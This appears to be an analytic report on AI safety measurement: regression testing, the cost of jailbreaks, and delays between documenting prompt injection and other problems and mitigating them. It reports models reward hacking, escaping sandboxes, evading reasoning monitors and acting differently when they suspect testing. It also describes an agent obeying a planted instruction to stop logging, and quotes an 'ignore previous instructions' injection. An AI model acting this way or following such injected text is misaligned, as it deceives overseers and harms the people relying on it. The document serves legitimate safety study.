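Rare failures take many attempts to find. METR spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and caught o3 reward hacking in about 1% of its attempts. If a model fails 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 attempts, but only a 26% chance in 30. Showing that a failure has become more common takes far more attempts. A tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual standard of statistical significance.

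Outside testers often get less time than METR had. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send, and computing costs have risen. Automated regression tests can still run quickly if the developer allows enough requests. A short test period is a bigger problem for slower work, such as inventing new attacks or checking whether an odd result is a real failure. Developers' own staff may have more time, but if they do the testing, the public has to rely on the company's account of its own product.

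### Whether developers catch and repair most regressions

One could reply that regressions are a normal part of engineering, and that developers usually find and fix them before they do much harm. A good deal of evidence supports this. xAI's faulty code was live for 16 hours. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days in 2025, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Gemma 4 was safer than Gemma 3, and the three model families whose code became less secure later recovered.

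Some failures have also become steadily rarer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate of prompt injection after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

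How quickly a company can fix a failure depends on the cause. It can change a chatbot's instructions within hours or go back to an older version, but a flaw that comes from training may last until the next model. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and took about four months to release a successor that gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. Open models are harder still to fix. Google cannot recall the copies of Gemma 3 that people have already downloaded, even if Gemma 4 is safer.

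The record of quick repairs is also biased, because it includes only regressions that someone noticed. This bias may grow as models get better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore be due to models acting more cautiously when they think they are being observed, although Anthropic also draws on monitoring, external tests and studies of the models' internal workings.

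After the Hugging Face break-in, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. Regression tests just before a public release would be too late to prevent that harm, so he and other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

Monitorability may be especially hard to restore if developers gain something by giving it up. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design in which a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. More of the reasoning can then happen where nobody can read it. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning, though they did not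 necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

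## Measuring jailbreak resistance by what an attack costs

The UK's AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so measuring only whether a model can be jailbroken shows no progress by any developer. The effort a jailbreak takes is a more informative measure, because it has risen sharply for some models and some kinds of request.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make. Of the models, 81 gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and only two provisionally passed. The result is alarming, but like most pass-or-fail results, it does not distinguish models that helped once or twice from models that helped most of the time.

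OpenAI thinks any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Whether it succeeds depends on how much time and effort attackers need, which also bears on the claim by Rando and colleagues that worst-case security has barely improved.

### Units of cost

Attacker cost is the expert time, money, computing or attempts needed to defeat a safeguard. Each way of measuring it leaves something out.

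| Unit | What testers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | How long a skilled team takes to find a working attack | How long a beginner would take |
| Attempts | How many tries an attacker needs | What each try costs, and the risk of a ban |
| Computing | The processor time or fees for an automated search | Human insight that would shorten the search |
| Bounty price | The reward that persuades an outsider to report a jailbreak | Attackers who would rather use it or sell it |
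| Skill | The least experienced person who succeeds | Differences between people with similar experience |

Expert time and computing time can both be converted into money, because each has an hourly price. Skill is harder to convert into time, because a beginner who spends ten times as long as an expert may still fail.

Some companies pay outsiders bounties to report ways around their safeguards. The size of the bounty by itself is weak evidence of what an attack costs. If a company offered $20,000 and someone claimed it within a day, the attack probably cost much less. If nobody claimed it for six months, an attack might cost more, or few skilled people might have tried. A useful bounty result would include the sum on offer, how many people took part, how long they spent and what they found.

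### Why attack success rates mislead

Researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. These rates usually depend on the language-model judges that Rando and colleagues criticised. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several of these judges with human ratings and finds that the judges did little better than chance on average.

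The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One automated judge flagged answers as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of those answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers met that threshold, although the paper swaps the corresponding percentages. The researchers then tested four other judges, partly on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake.

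False alarms especially distort comparisons between attacks that make different numbers of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attacker who tries once has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but one who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one. Researchers usually count a single flagged answer as a success, so the second attack looks much better even if neither ever works. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

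The paper corrects for this with a simple formula:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged answers that are really harmful

Correcting the reported success rates can reverse the ranking of two attacks. For example, an attack with a reported rate of 90% has a corrected rate of 18% if only a fifth of its flagged answers are harmful, while an attack with a reported rate of 50% has a corrected rate of 30% if three-fifths are. In one of the paper's own comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

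The title somewhat overstates the result. People rated only answers that an initial judge had already flagged, which left out plain refusals and other easy cases. Automated judges would probably do much better on all of a model's answers. The study also cannot show how many harmful answers the initial judge missed. People rated whether the model had complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

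Measuring cost does not remove this difficulty, since testers still have to decide when an attack has succeeded. If they stop at an attack that only seemed to work, they will report too low a cost. OpenAI partly avoided the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by checking whether a jailbroken model could complete tasks from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.6% of tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one from OpenAI's automated search, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

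### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The most detailed public figures on expert time come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's testers posed as attackers and recorded how long they took to find a universal jailbreak. They made four comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 42 |
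| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The fortyfold figure comes from the first comparison. On the earlier model, the testers used a vulnerability that was already public, and the model complied with 98% of harmful requests. On the later model, they had to develop a new and more complex attack, which took much longer and achieved 89% compliance.

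However, some of the 42-fold difference arises because the seven hours included inventing an attack, while the ten minutes covered finding and applying one that other people had already invented. If the testers had published their new attack, the next person might have needed only ten minutes. The comparison still shows progress, because the later model resisted the attacks that anyone could look up.

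The third comparison explains why reports about the same model can conflict. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that plays the attackers), observes that a model may look very robust in its developer's documentation and then produce toxic output for people on social media within days. Both reports can be accurate. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) explains that companies have concentrated their defenses on a narrow set of biological requests, and the same model may be easy to jailbreak for anything else. The institute also found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in categories where they refused other requests.

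Davies recalls that when he started, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse. The institute tested this by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models did slightly better, but the trend was far too weak to explain a fortyfold gain. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. It adds that a more capable model can become easier to attack if a weaker model is monitoring it.

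### Results from 2026

The institute's 2026 results show that skilled testers can still defeat strong safeguards within hours. They built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that the institute could not check how well the final version resisted attacks because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. In each of several rounds of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and OpenAI tried to block the ones it reported. Some worked on long tasks such as developing software exploits. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks despite OpenAI's efforts.

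These times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours from 2025, so they don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. The 2025 figure was for biological requests, while the 2026 ones were for cyberattacks, where developers find it harder to block attackers without also blocking security professionals. The testers of GPT-5.6 also had help that real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more time.

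### A price in dollars

FAR.AI measures the cost of an automated search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The expected cost of such a search is:

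expected cost = cost of each attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If an attempt costs $4 and one in 16 succeeds, the attacker should expect to spend $64 per success. If no attempt succeeds, testers can estimate only a minimum cost.

Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,200.

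The attacker's skill made a large difference to the success rate. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok, compared with 385 of 500 that experts had helped to design. On Gemini, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. The attacks designed with expert help were therefore about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The headline prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort, so a skilled one might pay much less.

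The two sets of results for GPT-5.6 Sol probably differ because the attackers were different. FAR.AI put the cost above $14,200, but the institute's experts found jailbreaks within hours, and even ten hours of their time would cost only $2,000 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. FAR.AI mostly recombined publicly documented techniques, which OpenAI could prepare for, while the institute's testers had inside information and could adapt their attacks. FAR.AI also published its results after OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported. An estimate of attack cost is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacker.

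### One jailbreak, many users

A jailbreak can cost less to use than to find, because people can share it. If an expert charges $200 an hour and takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, finding it costs $1,400. If 1,000 people then use it, that cost averages $1.40 per person.

The same sharing would reduce the cost of a ten-minute jailbreak from about $33 to about 3 cents. The later model would still cost 42 times as much to attack, but most people willing to pay 3 cents would also pay $1.40. Once a jailbreak is public, a large increase in the cost of discovering it may do very little to protect the model.

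How much protection remains depends on what else each user has to pay and how quickly the developer responds:

cost per use = cost of discovery ÷ number of uses before the fix + cost of each use

If the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten uses, each use has cost $140 instead of $1.40. Fast detection therefore keeps the cost per use high, which is another reason for the rapid response that Peng and colleagues studied. Developers can also raise the cost of each use by banning accounts. If every user had to spend $50 on a new account, sharing the jailbreak would reduce the cost per use only to $51.40.

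Bans are already common enough to affect research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly approach its limits on biological or cyber requests, and may restrict or close them. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts has many more chances to be noticed than one who needs ten, even if each attempt is cheap.

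### When cost deters

A rational attacker who wants money will go ahead only if:

expected gain > cost of the jailbreak + cost of using the model + expected cost of being caught

Casual users usually gain little from a jailbreak. Someone who wants to make a chatbot say something shocking might spend ten minutes on it, but probably not seven hours. Making a jailbreak take even a moderate amount of time or effort is therefore enough to deter these users.

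Profitable crime is harder to deter. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested the model without the public version's cyber safeguards, so a criminal would first have to jailbreak it. If the jailbreak cost $1,400, the total would be $1,568. A criminal with a 2% chance of collecting a $100,000 ransom would expect $2,000 on average, and might consider the attack worthwhile even before reusing the jailbreak on other victims. A real company might be harder to break into, or the jailbreak might cost far more, but the costs in this example are small compared with what a successful attack can earn.

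Terrorists may not care about money, so a price of $1,400 or even $14,000 might not stop them. Lack of skill is probably a greater obstacle. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, and hiring an expert would mean telling someone else about the plan. Expert hours are a reasonable measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, but converting them into a price works poorly for people who cannot safely hire experts.

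Attackers can also switch to a different model. If several models would be equally useful to them, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest one to break. Among FAR.AI's four results, that is Grok's, at $58, and it would stay at $58 even if Anthropic or OpenAI made its own model ten times as expensive to break. Stronger defenses still matter when the better-defended model can do something dangerous that the others cannot, because an attacker who switches then gets less capable help.

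### Two models and one team

The evidence that jailbreaks take more effort over time is weaker than the fortyfold figure makes it appear. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the figure compares two unnamed models on one kind of request, so it does not establish that a typical new model is 40 times as hard to break as the one before.

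The other comparisons are more reassuring because they show that developers can make attacks harder. The institute found tenfold differences between companies, and FAR.AI found an even larger gap with a different method. Since capability explains little of the variation, a company with weak safeguards could probably make attacks much harder by adopting its competitors' methods. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence that other companies already use. However, only repeated measurements would show that attacks are getting harder across the industry as a whole.

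Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. A single search may be lucky or unlucky. The times also all come from the institute's own experts, and if they become more skilled, an unchanged safeguard will seem to get weaker. The real improvement between 2024 and 2025 could therefore have been larger than 42-fold, because the team that took seven hours had more experience than the team that took ten minutes.

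Several teams working under the same conditions would give a more reliable estimate. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more than a month to look for universal jailbreaks, but did not publish how long each one took. A better study would give each team the same access to an old and a new model, vary which they attacked first, and report the spread of times as well as the average.

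### Attackers who learn and automate

Expert hours could become a poor measure of jailbreak resistance if attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team using an automated tool to overcome one system's refusals. Suppose an expert spends 400 hours building such a tool, at a cost of $80,000, and it then finds a jailbreak in each new model for $100. The first jailbreak costs $80,100, but the average cost over 100 models is $900.

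Davies expects attackers to keep improving. He says that over two years his team has responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. An attack cost measured in 2025 can therefore fall when someone invents a new technique, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

Defenders can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips (a common AI processor) searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. The company can fix what it finds before attackers see the model, and one fix protects every user. But the institute's testers still found jailbreaks within hours, so even a very large search does not guarantee that attacks will be costly. Testers need to repeat their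 measurements with current tools and report computing alongside expert time. Otherwise, a shift from human effort to automated search will look like a fall in total cost when the cost has only moved from expert time to computing.

### Open weights

Most of the gains are in models that companies run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. The developer cannot ban the user or, as with Gemma 3, repair the copies that people already have. The institute's experts needed 20 minutes to jailbreak one such model. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 copies with their safeguards already removed, and all 13 failed.

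The problem is worse than the 20 minutes suggests, because one person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which everyone else can then use with almost no time or money. No fix limits the number of uses in the formula for cost per use. An attacker who can get enough help from an open model doesn't need to jailbreak a closed one, however difficult that becomes.

The main reply is that open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. In its 2025 report, the institute put the gap at four to eight months and said it had narrowed. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay cheap, widespread access to a dangerous capability. Governments and companies can use the delay to fix vulnerable software or improve defences against disease. But a few months may not be enough, and the cost of building a model of a given capability has historically fallen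 quickly.

Developers may also be able to make open models safer before release by removing certain harmful material from the training data. The institute cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, although it is unclear how well it works in practice. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism recommends this kind of filtering, and wants developers to measure how hard each model's safeguards are to remove and publish the result before releasing the model.

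## How long it takes from first documentation to a deployed mitigation

Mitigation lag is the time from the first public documentation of a problem to a mitigation in deployed products. For five well-known problems with language models, this took 16 to 32 months. That range excludes problems that still have no mitigation, and it depends heavily on which dates mark the start and end.

### When the clock starts and stops

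The time from documentation to mitigation for prompt injection can be counted from May 2022, when Jon Cefalu reported the attack privately to OpenAI, as Selvi recounts in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022). The more obvious start date is September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack. There are also at least four reasonable end dates.

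| The clock stops when | Date | Months since the public posts | Months since the private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a technique that helps | April 2024 | 19 | 23 |
| A product first uses it | July 2024 | 22 | 26 |
| Leading developers widely use defences | By February 2026 | At most 41 | At most 45 |
| A defence holds under deliberate attack | Not yet | 50 so far | 54 so far |

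The instruction hierarchy is a technique that trains a model to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything the model reads while doing a task. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) dates the paper on the technique to April 2024. OpenAI first used it in GPT-4o mini that July, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s latest model will block the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ loophole*. The date for wide use is a judgement, based on both OpenAI and Anthropic publishing prompt injection results by February 2026.

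Depending on the end date chosen, prompt injection can therefore look like a quick success, at 19 months, or a failure, at 54 months and counting. The comparison below uses the date of first deployment because it is the easiest to establish for other problems. This choice favors developers, because the measured time ends at the first fix even if that fix is weak.

### Prompt injection since 2022

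Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 followed it. He then tried adding longer and longer warnings to the prompt, as Willison describes in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Pranksters soon used the same trick to hijack a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and the AI Incident Database lists the episode.

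In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, published four days after his first post on the attack, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack that slips commands into a database through a web form. Programmers can stop it by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model processes both as text.

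At first, attackers had to type malicious instructions to the model themselves. By February 2023, researchers had shown that attackers could instead plant the instructions in outside material for a model to read. In 2025 this became a practical threat with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a crafted email make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Wedd describes EchoLeak as the first documented attack of its kind on a product in use.

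Agents then gave attackers more to gain. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a case, described by Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point, at a company that had AI agents reading its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction into the header of a web request, telling the agent to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed, and nobody saw what the attackers did next. Zhang and colleagues trace a similar progression, from direct attacks in 2022 to attacks on groups of cooperating agents from 2025, and argue that developers have repeatedly deployed new capabilities faster than defences.

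Developers also began to measure the problem properly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card shows that in one setting, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The largest reported gains came later that year. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their original task. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An early version discovered a new type of attack, which planted fake reasoning for the target model to follow. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6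 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Two months later, these hidden instructions succeeded about 18 times less often against GPT-6 Astra.

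These are OpenAI's own tests, and they use the same kind of automated attacker that helped to train the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study that gives a reason for caution. Researchers from three universities used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. Under new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the model trained on the larger collection did worse, with 19 tasks hijacked in the worst case compared with 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

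The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection added few new ideas. They built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

In late 2026, prompt injection attempts therefore succeed much less often against the best models, but the problem is still unsolved. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks prompt injection as the top generative AI risk, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). Attackers are still using it. Between July and October, the security company Ox Security scanned 542,207 software components, including MCP servers, which connect agents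 to outside tools. It found prompt injection or a related attack in 22% of the servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

### Lags for seven problems

Each lag in the table runs from a prominent public demonstration of the problem in the relevant type of system to when a product first included a measure against it. For problems without a mitigation, the lag runs to November 2026.

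| Problem | First documented | First mitigation in a product | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | September 2020 | January 2022 (InstructGPT) | 16 |
| Misleading written reasoning | June 2025 | None yet | 17 so far |
| Memorised training data | December 2020 | June 2022 (GitHub Copilot) | 18 |
| Hallucination | May 2020 | January 2022 (InstructGPT) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | July 2024 (GPT-4o mini) | 22 |
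| Sycophancy | December 2022 | August 2025 (GPT-5) | 32 |
| Altered images that fool classifiers | December 2013 | None in general use | 155 so far |

Nobody has solved or dissolved any of the seven problems. The two without a date in the third column also have no mitigation.

For toxic output, the lag starts with the tests by Gehman and colleagues. For hallucination, it starts with a Google study that found AI-written summaries often contained invented facts. Both lags end with InstructGPT, though it reduced toxic output only modestly. For memorisation, the lag starts when researchers recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, and ends when GitHub released its Copilot coding assistant with an optional filter for suggestions that match public code. For sycophancy, it starts with Anthropic research showing that larger models tended to repeat a user's views back, and ends with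 GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to be less sycophantic. Using the withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 as the end point instead would shorten the sycophancy lag to 28 months.

Misleading reasoning means that a model's written reasoning looks harmless while the model misbehaves, so monitors miss the misbehaviour. Wedd dates the evidence for this to June 2025. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors of its reasoning, and was still investigating in September 2026, though companies may already use other kinds of monitoring. The problem of altered images has gone longest without a standard mitigation. Defences exist, but none is routinely built into image classifiers.

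### Counting the problems that are still waiting

The five finished rows in the table have lags of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 32 months, so their median is 20 months. This median understates the typical lag because it excludes the two unfinished rows, and problems that take longer to mitigate are more likely to be unfinished when someone makes the table.

Statisticians call the unfinished rows right-censored, which means that the true lag is longer than the time observed so far, by an unknown amount. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. At every time *t* when at least one problem gets a mitigation:

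share still waiting after *t* = share still waiting before *t* × (1 − number mitigated at *t* ÷ number under observation just before *t*)

| Month | Under observation | Mitigated | Calculation | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 100% × 6/7 | 86% |
| 18 | 5 | 1 | 86% × 4/5 | 69% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 69% × 3/4 | 51% |
| 22 | 3 | 1 | 51% × 2/3 | 34% |
| 32 | 2 | 1 | 34% × 1/2 | 17% |

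The number of problems under observation falls from seven to five between the first two rows because toxic output got a mitigation after 16 months and misleading reasoning has been documented for only 17 months. The median is now 22 months instead of 20. It is the first time at which the share of problems still waiting for a mitigation is half or less.

That is a small change, but the average rises from 21.6 months for the five finished lags to 40 months when the two unfinished problems are included with their time so far. The true average must be higher still, because neither of those problems has a deployed mitigation yet. The estimate also leaves 17% of problems without a mitigation after 32 months, whereas from the finished cases alone, every problem would appear to have one by then.

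Seven problems picked by hand cannot support a precise estimate, and changing a single date can shift the result substantially. For example, researchers had shown in February 2018 that smaller language models memorise secrets from their training text. If memorisation were counted as documented from then, its lag would be 52 months and the Kaplan–Meier median would rise from 22 to 32 months. The method also assumes that recently documented problems will take about as long as older ones, which may be wrong if newer problems are harder or if developers now react faster. If a mitigation counted only once it had held under deliberate attack, none of the seven problems would count as mitigated and there would be no median.

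### From lags to the size of the stock

Lags matter for the main dispute because they help to determine how many problems are open at once. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the relationship:

average stock = arrival rate × average time in the stock

If researchers document six new problems a year and each stays open for three years on average, 18 are open at a typical moment. This holds however much the time varies from problem to problem, as long as the average is right.

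But Little's law uses the average, which is the figure that censoring distorts most. With six new problems a year, the 21.6-month average from finished cases predicts about 11 problems awaiting a first mitigation, while the 40-month average predicts 20. Both predictions cover only problems with no mitigation. The total number of open problems depends on how long it takes to solve or dissolve a problem, which is longer than the time to a first mitigation. None of the seven problems has been solved or dissolved.

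Little's law can't be applied if some problems never close, because the average time a problem stays open is then infinite. For example, six new problems might appear each year, of which five close after three years on average and the sixth never closes. The five would contribute a steady 15 open problems, and the permanent ones would add one more every year. About 25 problems would be open after ten years and about 35 after twenty. Someone who studied only closed problems would still find a three-year lag and predict a stable number of open problems.

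### When discovery outpaces repair

The stock can also grow without limit even if every problem is fixable, because repair teams can only do so much at once. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this for software flaws that AI helps to find. In the model, the number of new repair jobs depends on how many flaws are hidden in the code, how quickly people find them, and what share of the findings are real and worth fixing. The backlog then changes as follows:

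change in backlog = new repair jobs − repairs completed

A team falls behind when flaws that need repair are found faster than it can fix them. Suppose a company's software contains 100 hidden flaws, its testers find 5% of them each month, and 80% of those found need a repair, which makes four repairs a month. A team that can complete ten a month will keep up as long as AI makes discovery no more than 2.5 times as fast. If AI makes it four times as fast, 16 repairs are needed in the first month and six are left over.

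Whether the backlog keeps growing depends on how quickly programmers add new flaws. If they add none, testers eventually run out of flaws to find and the team can catch up. If they add flaws faster than the team can repair them, faster discovery produces a permanent and growing backlog. Faghani therefore distinguishes the temporary shock of AI finding old flaws from the lasting pressure of new code.

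Faghani also simulated 260 connected computer systems in which unrepaired flaws help attackers spread. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, with discovery eight times as fast, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, separating systems from one another gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. These results are evidence against his claim in the abstract that separation can limit the spread more than faster repair does in such networks. None of this is a forecast, because he chose the model's settings and did not fit them to real data.

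Unlike the company in this example, AI developers can build repair into training. GPT-Red's attacks went straight into the training of GPT-5.6, so engineers did not have to fix each new one individually. The backlog is more likely to build up where a fix needs human judgement or a new idea.

### Repair times in software

In *SoK*, a November preprint, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a decade of public records on software vulnerabilities to examine the common fear that AI will find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Published vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

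Repair times barely changed between 2016 and 2026. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reported flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year. Google became slightly faster at fixing flaws in its Chrome browser, with the median for outside reports falling from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

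However, the Zero Day Initiative figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so they have the same bias as the five finished rows in the table of AI problems. A growing backlog of unfixed reports would not show up in them until vendors fixed the old ones. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, which is a faint sign of such a backlog, but that figure comes from only 28 cases over six weeks.

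The share of reports that get fixed is more revealing. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for flaws, had 82 of its 87 reports fixed by October 2026. Of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to outside maintainers, 165 (about 5%) had been fixed by November. The median repair time for those reports is not yet known because most remain unfixed. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports. Low repair rates for reports sent in bulk also predate language models.

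Software's four months and AI's two years cover problems of different scope, so the gap doesn't show that AI developers are slow. A software report usually concerns one flaw in one program, which is more like a single jailbreak than like jailbreaks in general. A whole class of software flaws is a better comparison. Memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, largely because Google wrote new code in languages that prevent them. Even a successful effort against a well-understood class of problem can therefore take six years or more and still not eliminate it.

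### The Governance Lag Index

A much longer figure sometimes appears in discussions of AI safety delays. Failure-First, a small project on the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, reports a median of 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years, in its Governance Lag Index. The index measures how long governments take to gain the power to enforce a rule about a documented failure, so it concerns legal delay and not the time until a product improves. Wedd's working paper defines it as the sum of three intervals:

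(framework − documentation) + (enactment − framework) + (enforcement − enactment)

The middle dates cancel, so the total delay is the enforcement date minus the documentation date. Only nine of the 90 events in the dataset have an enforcement date, so the median describes only the 10% of cases that reached enforcement. As with the AI mitigations, including the other 81 could make the typical delay much longer, though some of them may lack an enforcement date only because they are recent.

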